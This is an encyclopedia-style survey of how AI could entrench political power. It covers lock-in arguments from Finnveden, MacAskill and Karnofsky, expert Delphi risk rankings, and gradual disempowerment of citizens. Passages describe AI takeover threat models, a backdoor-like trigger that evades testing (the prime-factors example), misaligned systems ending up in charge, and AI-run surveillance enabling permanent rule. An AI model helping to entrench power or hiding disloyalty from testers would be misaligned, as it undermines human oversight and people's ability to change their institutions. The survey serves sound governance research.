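# AI and entrenched political power: long-term risks and the institutions proposed to monitor them

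## AI political actors, entrenchment and the main categories of risk

Research on the political power of artificial intelligence (AI) is part of AI governance, the study of how societies make rules for AI systems and the companies that build them. It covers software used in public decisions, such as programs that screen benefit claims or prepare briefings for officials, and organisations that gain political influence by building, owning or selling such software. Much of the research deals with present effects on elections, public administration and regulation. Other research examines whether, over decades or longer, AI systems or the people who control them could gain power that later generations could not take back.

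Lawyers, political scientists and AI safety researchers who write about AI and political power do not share a vocabulary. A writer may say that AI is "taking power" when a software company lobbies hard, when a ministry cannot switch off a program, or when elections can no longer remove a government. These situations differ in who holds the power and in how hard it would be to end their hold on it.

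### Actors, organisations and influence

An AI actor is an AI system that itself makes political decisions, advises on them or argues for them. An AI-driven organisation is a company, party, agency or other body in which AI makes most of the decisions, or whose power comes from building or controlling AI. An AI developer managed entirely by humans is therefore an AI-driven organisation but not an AI actor. The distinction matters in practice because a company has directors and assets, so a court can fine it and a parliament can summon its chief executive, whereas a language model cannot be fined. Political influence, whether held by software or by an organisation, is the ability to change what public authorities decide or who holds office. Voters, newspapers and trade unions also have it, and having it is not improper.

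The line between a tool and an actor is debatable. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) addresses it with a model of four holders of power. The first three are People (individuals and communities), the State (government institutions) and Enterprises (companies, banks and other centres of private economic power). The model groups a university or charity with whichever of these funds it and holds it to account. In the older picture, these three check one another, and technology is only their means of doing so. The paper adds some AI systems as a fourth holder of power, which checks the others and also needs to be checked.

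Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count software as an actor when others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. The software does not have to be conscious. Courts and governments began treating corporations as actors for similarly practical reasons, without supposing that a corporation has a mind. A market does not count as an actor, because it has no bounded unit whose outputs anyone could regulate or contest. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also divide power into five kinds: economic power, power over data and what counts as fact, power over how people interpret those facts, authority that people accept as legitimate, and physical force. They think AI could in principle hold all five, and that its power is currently most obvious over facts and their interpretation.

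The model is a conceptual proposal designed for liberal democracies with market economies. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that an AI system derives all its legitimacy from the people and institutions that design it and rely on it. If so, what looks like a program's power over a ministry will often be the supplier's power. A weakness of the model, then, is that its diagram gives AI its own corner, which can hide the supplier. Keeping "AI actor" and "AI-driven organisation" as separate terms guards against that.

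A second difficulty is that the test requires that others cannot easily bypass the software, which combines two separate questions, whether a system takes part in decisions and whether anyone can get rid of it. In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign grades instead. The algorithm marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, the public protested, and ministers abandoned it and went back to teachers' assessments. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use this case to show how brittle trust in algorithms is, but it also shows that a government could at once drop software that had briefly had great influence over public decisions.

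### Entrenchment and lock-in

Influence or a rule is entrenched when it has become much harder to remove than it was to establish. The American law professors Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, give a looser general definition: political change has become more difficult than it otherwise would, or should, be. The words "or should" are open to dispute because they require a view about how easy change ought to be. Comparing the effort of removal with the effort of establishment avoids most of that dispute, because the votes, money and years each one takes can be counted, at least roughly.

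Levinson and Sachs distinguish formal from functional entrenchment. Formal entrenchment works through legal rules about how change happens, such as a two-thirds requirement for amending a constitution. Functional entrenchment gets the same result by political means. In their account, a government can do this by passing policies that strengthen its allies or weaken its opponents, changing who belongs to the political community, or moving a decision to a body friendlier to its side.

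Their examples come from ordinary politics. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican-controlled legislature sharply cut collective bargaining rights for public-sector unions, which generally support Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. No legal barrier protects Social Security, the American public pension programme, from repeal. It survives because it gave millions of people a reason to defend it, as President Franklin Roosevelt intended when he designed it.

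Lock-in is much stronger than entrenchment. An important feature of the long-term future is locked in once it is very unlikely to change. Entrenchment comes in degrees and can wear off. Social Security is entrenched, for example, but an ordinary act of Congress could still abolish it. A claim of lock-in is about probability over a very long time, and there is no established case of AI having caused lock-in.

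One form lock-in might take is what Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call permanent human disempowerment. Humanity would lose meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it, possibly while remaining alive and prosperous. They do not count handing decisions to AI as disempowerment in itself, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

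### Four test cases

The first example is a chatbot that drafts a minister's speeches. It is an AI actor because speeches argue for political decisions, but only just, because the minister edits the draft and answers for what she says. It would not count under the stricter test of Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, since she can bypass it by writing the speech herself. It is not entrenched either, because dropping it is about as easy as adopting it was. The case is more worrying if most ministers and most of their opponents draft with the same two or three models, because any slant in those models would then turn up in many speeches at once. That would be a large gain in influence, but everyone involved could still stop using the models.

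A benefits agency that can no longer work without one AI supplier is nearly the reverse case. Whether it involves an AI actor depends on what the software does. Software that approves claims or scores them for fraud qualifies, because it makes or advises on a public authority's decisions, but software that only transcribes telephone calls does not. The supplier is entrenched in either case, because the agency signed up through one round of procurement but would have to rebuild much of its operation to leave.

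Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe how an organisation gets into this position. Managers redesign procedures around the system's outputs, staff become expert in working with it, and other software comes to depend on it. Eventually, people find it easier to modify the system than to imagine working without it. The paper's example is the fraud-detection system of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which by their account flagged around 200,000 legitimate claims. They write that the department paused parts of the system in response to public criticism, but its underlying logic stayed in place.

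The law can deepen this kind of dependence. American legislatures may not pass unrepealable statutes. But as Serkin points out in *Public Entrenchment through Private Law*, governments can bind their successors through contracts and property deals, and local governments have become adept at it. Courts and state legislatures have also narrowed some of the ways out, such as eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use. The benefits agency's practical dependence probably matters more than its contract, because it would remain after the contract expired. Even so, the agency is a long way from lock-in. It has lost most of its replacement options, in Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, but a parliament willing to fund a slow and painful migration could still order one.

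A human-run campaign committee funded by AI investors involves no AI actor, since people choose its candidates and approve its advertisements. It counts indirectly as an AI-driven organisation because its money comes from AI. It has political influence, but those facts alone do not make that influence entrenched, because the committee must raise and spend money again at every election and rival donors can outspend it. Its influence would become entrenched if the politicians it helped to elect passed laws that hampered its opponents, or moved decisions about AI to a level of government more favourable to it. Levinson and Sachs describe both among their functional mechanisms of entrenchment.

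The last case does not involve AI. Suppose voters adopt a constitution by a simple majority in a referendum, and changing it requires a two-thirds vote of the legislature and a second referendum. The constitution is popular, and it is also literally entrenched, because removing a clause is much harder than adopting it was.

Few people would call that constitution a danger, so entrenchment cannot always be bad. Levinson and Sachs note that constitutional entrenchment is widely accepted. Its admirers credit it with providing stability and protecting rights. It is also nearly universal, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Constitutionalism* cite New Zealand, whose constitution consists almost wholly of ordinary statutes, as a sign that a country may be able to do without it. *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* argues that entrenching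 rights and the democratic process is easier to justify than entrenching an economic policy or a cultural tradition. That ranking makes sense because protecting free elections keeps almost everything else open to change, while protecting one supplier or one tax rate only rules out a change.

A sceptic could object that the concept of entrenchment is now too broad to be useful, and Levinson and Sachs partly agree. Once functional entrenchment counts, entrenchment becomes harder to distinguish from ordinary democratic politics, because any successful programme creates people who will defend it. The objection has merit, so calling something entrenched does not settle whether it is wrong. For both the benefits agency and the constitution, that depends on what has become hard to change and whether the people living under it still have a workable way to undo it.

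### Four categories of risk

The long-term worries about AI and political power fall into four groups, according to who would gain.

| Category | Who gains power | Must anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| States that stop needing citizens | Governments, and the officials or systems that run them | No. It can follow from many separate decisions to replace workers, soldiers and officials |
| Small groups that control AI | A ruler, a company's leadership or a faction in the armed forces | Yes. Someone has to set out to take or keep power |
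| Companies with money and indispensable products | AI developers, their suppliers and their investors | Partly. Lobbying is deliberate, but dependence can grow out of routine purchasing |
| AI systems acting in politics themselves | The systems, or whoever designs and instructs them | No. Officials may hand over decisions for convenience, and a system may pursue goals that nobody chose |

The column on intent matters because intent affects what evidence a watchdog could find. Participants in a plot may leave documents or lose their nerve, but a state that slowly stops needing its citizens may leave only a long series of sensible-looking budget decisions. Researchers call the broader process gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

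Sienicki and Sienicki instead classify the dangers by how they start. Their pathways are autonomous misalignment (a system acts on objectives that its designers did not intend), harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. One starting point can lead to several of the dangers in the table. Competition, for example, could push governments to automate their armies and ministries to buy from whichever company is ahead. They stress that none of this requires a malevolent machine. They also insist that each step in such a chain needs its own evidence, so proof of heavy dependence on AI does not establish that the dependence is irreversible.

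The rows also overlap. If a government came to rely on a single AI company for its administration and defence, the company would gain political power from its commercial position, and its few leaders would be a small group in control of AI. The benefits agency is in the row for companies today, but it would move towards the row for states if automated offices spread until the government no longer needed the cooperation of its own staff.

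### How experts rank the risks

In two recent studies, experts placed concentrated power near the top of their concerns. Both studies used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer questionnaires over several rounds without knowing who gave which answer. Between rounds, they can typically see a summary of the group's answers and reasons and revise their own answers.

For the larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. The panel considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. For each risk they claimed to know about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and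 once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Eighty experts claimed expertise in "power centralization", which the study defines as AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially those with powerful AI systems.

Panellists who rated power centralization gave it on average an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years under business as usual (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). The estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. With precautions, the estimate for power centralization fell to 11%, and it was one of five risks still above 10%. One panellist explained why the risk persists by saying that the companies building AI are often also the best placed to benefit from it, a cycle that technical fixes alone would struggle to reverse. When Saeri and colleagues separately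 asked the whole panel to name up to three top concerns, weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with 26.8% and power centralization second with 23.5%.

The 18% covers more than the chance of an AI-backed dictatorship. The scale for catastrophic harm included "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", but also more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, and panellists had different outcomes in mind. One justified a weighting towards severe harm by describing how large AI companies could squeeze out start-ups and wipe out their investors. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in may belong with harms far worse than the million deaths grouped with it. They also warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that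 power centralization has no historical base rate to anchor an estimate. The panel's ranking of this risk near the top is better evidence than the percentage.

The European study is much smaller. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, invited 203 specialists in AI policy and heard from 29 of them over two rounds between April and June 2024. Most were academics, think-tank and NGO staff, or officials of the European Commission and Parliament, and only three came from industry. When asked to pick up to three of the most prominent risks to democratic societies, 55% chose the concentration of power in AI companies, 46% chose disinformation and 41% chose algorithmic discrimination.

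Those percentages describe 22 people. Twelve chose concentration of power and ten chose disinformation, so only two respondents separate the top two risks. The figures record individual first-round answers, not a consensus reached by deliberation. Ojanen and colleagues used a variant called a Policy Delphi, which aims to bring out disagreement. They asked this question only in the first round, so nobody revised an answer after seeing what the others thought, and they let new people join for the second. The concern reappears in a question about gaps in the European Union's approach to AI, where 12 respondents chose the concentration of power in the largest American AI companies and the threat of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees.

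Neither study matches the four categories closely. The European question was about companies. Saeri and colleagues' category combines companies, small groups and any other holder of powerful AI, and also covers economic inequality. AI systems that themselves act in politics fall partly under other headings in their list, such as misaligned goals and the loss of human agency.

The time horizons are short, too. The 272 experts were judging harm by 2030. Ojanen and colleagues asked their respondents about AI's overall effect on society within two decades. 18% expected extreme risks, and several said near- and medium-term harms to society worried them more than existential risk. An estimate for 2030, or even for the 2040s, gives little guidance on whether a political arrangement could last for centuries. That depends on whether AI could remove what has ended such arrangements in the past.

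## Why AI could make political arrangements last much longer

Regimes and official doctrines have mostly ended because of foreign intervention, the death of leaders, revolt at home, or new technology that favoured different values. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could weaken or remove each of these causes (summary posted October 2022; full text released by Forethought, 2023).

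Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without conquering it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because people in non-totalitarian countries were so obviously richer and happier.

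Caplan also thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, since each new leader could see things differently from the last. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be true if most dictators lose power for reasons other than old age. If so, abolishing ageing would do little to extend a typical dictator's rule, but more to preserve the ideology of a stable one-party state.

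Some coups succeed because the soldiers or police a regime depends on join the plotters or stand aside. Rebels can also beat loyal forces if the regime is weak enough. Technology usually changes political arrangements more slowly. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, adds more ordinary reasons why political arrangements change. Governments have never been able to monitor everything in their territory, bad weather and shortages disrupt their plans, and most elected leaders are trying to improve people's lives rather than to keep things as they are.

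### The argument and its conditions

Finnveden and colleagues assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, they argue, people could store a detailed specification of almost any goal without losing information, and build institutions out of AI systems that pursued the goal competently and faithfully until something outside stopped them. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution together and gave it the means to defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years. The goal might be to keep decisions democratic, ban certain weapons, honour a particular religion, or do whatever some group of people would have wanted.

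This conclusion depends on demanding conditions: AI must reach human level, someone must solve the alignment problem (how to make AI systems do what their designers intend), and the institution must at some point have uncontested military and economic dominance. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, and they discuss only briefly how likely anyone is to build one.

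They call the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could survive by never changing. They put the probability that stability is feasible for a trillion years at 20% or more. Most political worries are about much shorter periods. An arrangement that lasted 500 years would be permanent for everyone now alive, and it would not require perfect storage or perfect loyalty.

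### Storing a goal

Suppose an institution keeps ten copies of the file that specifies its goal and replaces any lost copies at the end of each year. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Over a billion years, the risk adds up to about 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion.

Most of that safety comes from replacing the lost copies. If nobody replaced them, the chance of even one of the ten lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 2,300. The calculation therefore assumes an institution that notices and repairs damage.

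Finnveden did a more realistic version of the calculation after the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would need to last a billion years. At the error rate Finnveden assumed for ordinary computer memory, a single bit has a 0.4% chance of surviving that long unaltered. If the institution stores every bit five times and resets each group of five to its majority value once a day, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving intact. Finnveden then added five separate sites to guard against earthquakes and careless deletion. If each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day and takes a day to restore, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one site will be working at all times over the billion years.

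The scheme takes 25 times the original storage, so 96% of the total goes to backups. Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that used its storage this way would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that it could reserve the scheme for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

These probabilities are so small because the copies are assumed to fail independently. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year of an event that destroys every copy at once, such as a world war or a fault in software that all the sites run, the yearly risk of losing the file rises from 10⁻²⁰ to about 10⁻⁶. That is a hundred trillion times higher, and it gives the file a 63% chance of disappearing within a million years. Keeping twenty copies instead of ten would cut the risk from independent failures to 10⁻⁴⁰ but would not noticeably change the total.

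A yearly risk of one in a million is a reasonable figure to try. It is equivalent to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters pose an existential risk to humanity of about 1 in 10,000 this century. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate but think an AI civilisation would be much hardier than a human one, because it would not catch biological diseases and could run on nuclear power while dust from an asteroid or a volcano blocked out the sun.

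Finnveden and colleagues accept that large-scale damage can't be assumed to hit each part of an institution independently, and conclude that only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy a well-dispersed one. The risk from intelligent action is much harder to estimate than the risk from asteroids. Identical copies of a program have identical security holes, so an attacker who can break one may be able to break them all. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about attacks of this kind, since a hack that a decentralised world would have contained might cause worldwide damage under centralised power.

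Even a perfectly stored rule can be unclear when circumstances change. People have preserved the Bible for many centuries, but nobody can ask its writers about a dilemma created by a new technology. Similarly, a rule that all major decisions must be democratic does not specify whether AI systems may vote, or whether a woman who makes a thousand digital copies of herself gets a thousand votes.

Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest that an institution could store minds as well as text. A stored mind could be an emulation of a human brain, or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing borderline cases with the institution's founders. When a hard case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the mind and ask it for a ruling. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison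 and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

A founder's position can change, which makes it a less helpful guide. In 1791 Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether the Constitution allowed Congress to charter a national bank. Madison thought it did not, but in 1816, as president, he signed the charter of a second one. An institution that wanted his opinion would have to decide whether to store the Madison of 1791 or of 1816. The judge would also need a briefing on how the world had changed, and whoever wrote it could influence the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving many copies the same evidence and arguments in different orders and having them compare their conclusions. They expect this to reduce the arbitrariness a lot, but perhaps not to remove it.

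### Keeping AI systems faithful

The alignment problem remains unsolved, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in would require solving only a fairly easy version of it. Human-level systems would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superhuman one. A dominant institution could ban competing AI, which would allow its own systems to be slow, expensive and thoroughly checked. Those systems' values would not have to match the founders' exactly. If alignment fails altogether, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems would probably end up in charge.

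Testing could miss some kinds of disloyalty. For example, an AI system might behave perfectly until it is given the two prime factors of some enormous number. It could confirm the factors by multiplying them, but testers have no feasible way to find them, so no test would trigger the bad behaviour. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising a system whenever it receives an unprecedented input, and also inspecting its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could develop AI transparent enough to inspect in this way.

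A loyal system might also undergo value drift, a gradual and unintended shift in its goals, for example as a result of what it learns. Error correction doesn't prevent drift caused by learning, because the system is processing its data correctly and the new information itself changes its goals.

Finnveden agreed with a reader that the problem would largely disappear if AI systems kept their goals in a separate file that learning did not change. Human values, however, appear to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and the goals of AI systems may be too. In the comments on Leong's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), Matthew Barnett saw no strong reason why reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems through rewards, should give them a cleaner structure of goals than people have.

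Finnveden and colleagues answer that an institution could stay stable even if its individual systems drifted. It could regularly reset them to an earlier, well-tested state. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more, and many copies with slightly different backgrounds could vote on important decisions. If some line of thought kept leading systems astray, the institution could forbid it. At the extreme, it could end all philosophical and technological progress.

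The computer scientist Wei Dai, commenting on the 2022 summary, asked what would happen if every AI system in a civilisation had the same flaw in its reasoning. Dai imagined a civilisation devoted to producing pleasure, in which one system discovers a convincing but mistaken argument for a supposedly twice as efficient design. A vote among the systems would not catch the mistake, because they would all share the flaw and find the argument convincing.

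Finnveden broadly agreed. He expected open-minded civilisations with plenty of time to get most such questions right in the end. Those that cared only about avoiding drift could keep their AI systems away from anything resembling ethics or philosophy, though he thought this was a bad idea. Dai doubted that a society could stop doing philosophy and keep its technology, since deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He also thought feasibility was the wrong question. If the only workable method of lock-in destroyed 99% of the future's potential value, that loss would matter more than whether the method worked. The objection is fair, although a ruler who cares only about staying in power might accept the loss.

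### Groups that outlive their members

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would do much to keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* describes how software, which does not die of old age, still decays. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware, they tie together parts that used to be separate. Each further change then takes more work, until it is easier to discard the program and start again. Hanson sees the same pattern in legal codes and empires, and worries that a world government would decay too, with no outside competitor to replace it.

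The evidence on whether human organisations decay with age is mixed. Hanson cites *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) as finding that a company's risk of disappearing does not seem to change as it gets older. He also cites evidence that older firms grow more slowly, and a 2023 study of premodern states that found signs of decay with age. Even an organisation that does not decay, with a constant 1% risk of ending each year, would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

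Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, argued that groups in power could now become immortal. Barnett drew on Hanson's post in response, and doubted that any group would last very long without changing, dying or rotting. He thought some forms of lock-in were likely but was more sceptical of the radical scenarios.

Unlike any firm so far, an AI institution could bring back its original staff exactly as they were. That would restore their values, but it would not simplify the laws, software and supply chains that had built up in the meantime. The institution could avoid most of this complexity by changing as little as possible, and this is the case in which Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability. But a government that barely changes for centuries is safe only if no rival is advancing, so much of the case for very long stability depends on assuming that the government is dominant.

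### Rivals

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution could stay dominant, whether a small group had seized power or most of the world had agreed to set it up. They do not predict that any institution will become dominant. AI systems would do all the essential work of such an institution, so a strike or mutiny could not bring it down. It would have to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for uninhabited parts of space.

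The most extreme way to keep a political arrangement stable with AI would be to replace the entire population with loyal AI systems, which Finnveden and colleagues consider far more than stability would need. A less extreme way would be to have one loyal AI system watch each person all the time. They wrote that hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, rented for about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost nearly $88,000 a year, which no government could afford for a whole population. But they report that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. One decade at those rates would reduce the annual cost per person to between about $15,000 and $300. They think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough.

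Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove, because a government with total control at home can still be attacked from abroad. He suggests this threat might end if a head start of a few months gave the first country to develop advanced AI the equivalent of several centuries' lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack. Hanson is sceptical that a single power would pull ahead so quickly, and thinks MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* offers no other convincing route to a takeover.

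If rivals did prevent dominance, people would not necessarily have more say over the future. Karnofsky describes a world in which military competition fills the galaxy with the most aggressive and hardest-working beings, regardless of what anyone wanted. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this kind of outcome an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The rise of agriculture is an earlier example. Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle prevent an evolutionary future, and finds it difficult to see what else would. Two of these three conditions would also make lock-in easier.

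Karnofsky calls his earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is "far from confident" in the reasoning, though he takes the possibility seriously. He also thinks most of his wider case for the importance of this century would hold without it. His doubts are mainly about rivalry, while Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about the loyalty of AI systems. They can set rivalry aside because they assume dominance from the start, but an estimate of how likely lock-in is, and not only whether it is possible, has to account for rivalry.

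### Who would want irrevocable rule

Finnveden and colleagues grant that very few people may want an institution they could never change, even if they changed their minds. But they argue that some authoritarian leaders seem to have wanted lasting influence, and that many groups would like to rule out certain disasters forever. AI could also speed up wars and shifts of power so much that leaders would need far more stable institutions just to protect themselves for their own lifetimes. Once those institutions existed, making them last longer might take little extra effort.

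Karnofsky also argues that a society that rejects lock-in today can reconsider next year, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in might be enough to make it permanent. If the chance of this were the same every year, it would eventually happen. But the chance may fall over time, because societies can learn from near misses and pass laws that make a repeat less likely.

Leaders could end up ruling permanently without choosing to at the outset. In what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, and then for another 40.

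Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose each stage is twice as long as the one before and has a 90% chance of success. Ten stages would cover about 10,000 years, and the chance of completing them all is 35%. That is remarkable by historical standards, but the chance keeps falling towards zero as stages are added. If the risk of failure instead halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the chance of never failing levels off at about 81%. Because the stages double in length, the leaders would have to cut their yearly risk by three-quarters from each stage to the next.

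### Lasting influence without complete lock-in

MacAskill's 2025 essay responds to the view that, apart from human extinction, the effects of present actions will eventually fade. He finds lock-in an awkward concept because no sharp line separates it from weaker kinds of lasting influence, so he proposes the concept of persistent path-dependence. An event has this kind of effect if history could easily have gone differently, the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it predictably changes how good the future is likely to be.

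If either the United States or China became the world's dominant power after superintelligence arrived, the long-run future could be quite different from what it would have been had the other country come out ahead. This could be true even if the dominant country's system of government later changed beyond recognition, so that nothing about it was locked in. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future turns out to be, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. These figures are his own judgement and are not based on data.

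He also describes mechanisms that do not depend on a single world government. Future societies may be able to choose the values of the AI systems they create, and even those of their children, so that new generations no longer bring new views. A dictator could then rule without mass surveillance, because the population would sincerely support the regime. Countries could sign treaties that AI systems enforce on both sides. If attacking became very difficult, several powers could each keep what they had indefinitely.

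MacAskill made an earlier version of the case in *What We Owe the Future*, comparing society to molten glass that can take many shapes before it cools and sets. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critique on the blog Crooked Timber, calls it contentious that society is now fairly plastic, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to go from plasticity to rigidity. The newer argument relies less on that historical pattern because it concerns how AI could affect the causes of change. It still depends on people being able to influence future values in a predictable direction. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, raised another problem. If several undying institutions with conflicting values fought or competed for ever, natural selection might decide the outcome and their founders'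 wishes might have little effect.

Path-dependence is an easier standard to meet than lock-in but harder to check, because a watchdog can observe that a government has become impossible to remove, but not that the world in a thousand years will be different because of who was ahead in 2030. For political monitoring, the useful part of MacAskill's argument is that short-term entrenchment could come to last much longer, which is a reason to look for it early.

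### The same methods in defence of democracy

The argument applies to democracies as well as tyrannies. Finnveden and colleagues think some kinds of stability may be crucial for liberal democracy to survive in the long run, since a democracy that could fall in any given century will probably fall eventually. They suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. Loyal AI systems could refuse to take part in a coup or to keep a defeated president in office, while leaving voters free to change any ordinary law.

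MacAskill argues that, paradoxically, preventing a worse lock-in requires locking in some institutions first. Hanson considers this remedy dangerous. He says MacAskill overlooks the risk that a central authority strong enough to regulate competition between nations and hold off change while humanity deliberates would also be strong enough to impose its own values. Interpretation is again a problem, because AI guardians of democracy would need a definition of a fair election, and whoever could edit that definition, or choose which stored judge to consult, might have more power than the voters. A sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it, would help only if the guardians could not waive it.

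In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argued against permanently locking in today's ideals, because even our best guesses may contain errors we cannot yet see. The US Constitution, for example, created a lasting system of representative government but also protected slavery, and it took a civil war to end that protection. AI guardians that allowed change only by lawful amendment would have tried to prevent the war, and might have preserved slavery for much longer.

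## How states could come to depend less on their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could lead people to lose most of their influence over their government, even if the constitution stayed the same and there was no coup, plot or sudden jump in what AI systems can do. In their account, people influence a society deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things, and also simply by being needed. Economies, armies and ministries run on human work and judgment, so whoever is in charge has to keep enough people fed, educated and willing to turn up. This second kind of influence is hard to notice because it has existed in every society so far. If AI did the work instead, that influence would shrink, and Kulveit and colleagues think that voting and striking would then achieve less too.

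They start from the claim that economies, cultures and states are currently "fairly aligned" with what people want, but they don't measure this alignment. Most of the argument would still hold if the alignment were weaker, because it requires only that governments treat people better than they would if they didn't need them.

### What governments need people for

States depend on their citizens most plainly for tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that rulers had to build more responsive institutions to get the taxes and soldiers they needed. A government funded by income tax collects more when its people learn skills and start businesses, and it relies on most of them to pay without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues also credit investment in education and the rule of law with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies two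 generations later. If AI systems came to do much of the work, profits from them would supply much of the revenue, and governments would have less reason to pay for schools.

Governments also need police and soldiers. The risk that they will stage a coup or refuse orders limits how harshly a government can treat them and the population they come from. Automating their work weakens both checks, and loyal AI forces could also help a small group seize power.

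Repressive states used to need many people to watch their citizens. In *AI and democracy* (2026), the economist Lionel Page reports that the East German secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants late in the regime, or about one for every 60 inhabitants. The regime had to pay or frighten all of them, and any of them could stop cooperating. If AI agents did the monitoring instead, a government would still need technicians, but it would be much easier to keep 5,000 technicians content than 280,000 officers and informants. Page also cites a study of government purchases in China that found that local unrest increased demand for facial recognition technology.

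Third, states depend on the judgment of officials, judges and police officers, who decide how a rule applies to a particular person. A caseworker who sees that a debt notice makes no sense can choose not to send it. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) uses Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, known as Robodebt, to show what happens without the caseworker. Debt notices stood unless welfare recipients could prove them wrong, and many could not. Because so few challenges got through, ministers heard little about the harm. *The Chancellor Trap* argues that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints long before the scale of the injustice forced a Royal Commission.

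Robodebt was fairly simple software, and the older checks eventually worked. A court challenge helped end the scheme, and the commission followed a change of government at an election. Officials can also abuse their discretion by taking bribes or favouring people like themselves. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a heavily automated state might have less petty corruption and better public services, but they worry that nobody inside it would be able to refuse to go along.

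Being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Medieval lords depended on their serfs' labour but gave them few rights, because serfs could not easily refuse to work. People can also have political influence for other reasons. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and rarely serve in armies, but elected governments court them because they vote. The argument that citizens lose influence when the state needs them less is therefore strongest for people who can withhold something the state needs, as organised workers can, and weaker for those whose influence comes only from voting.

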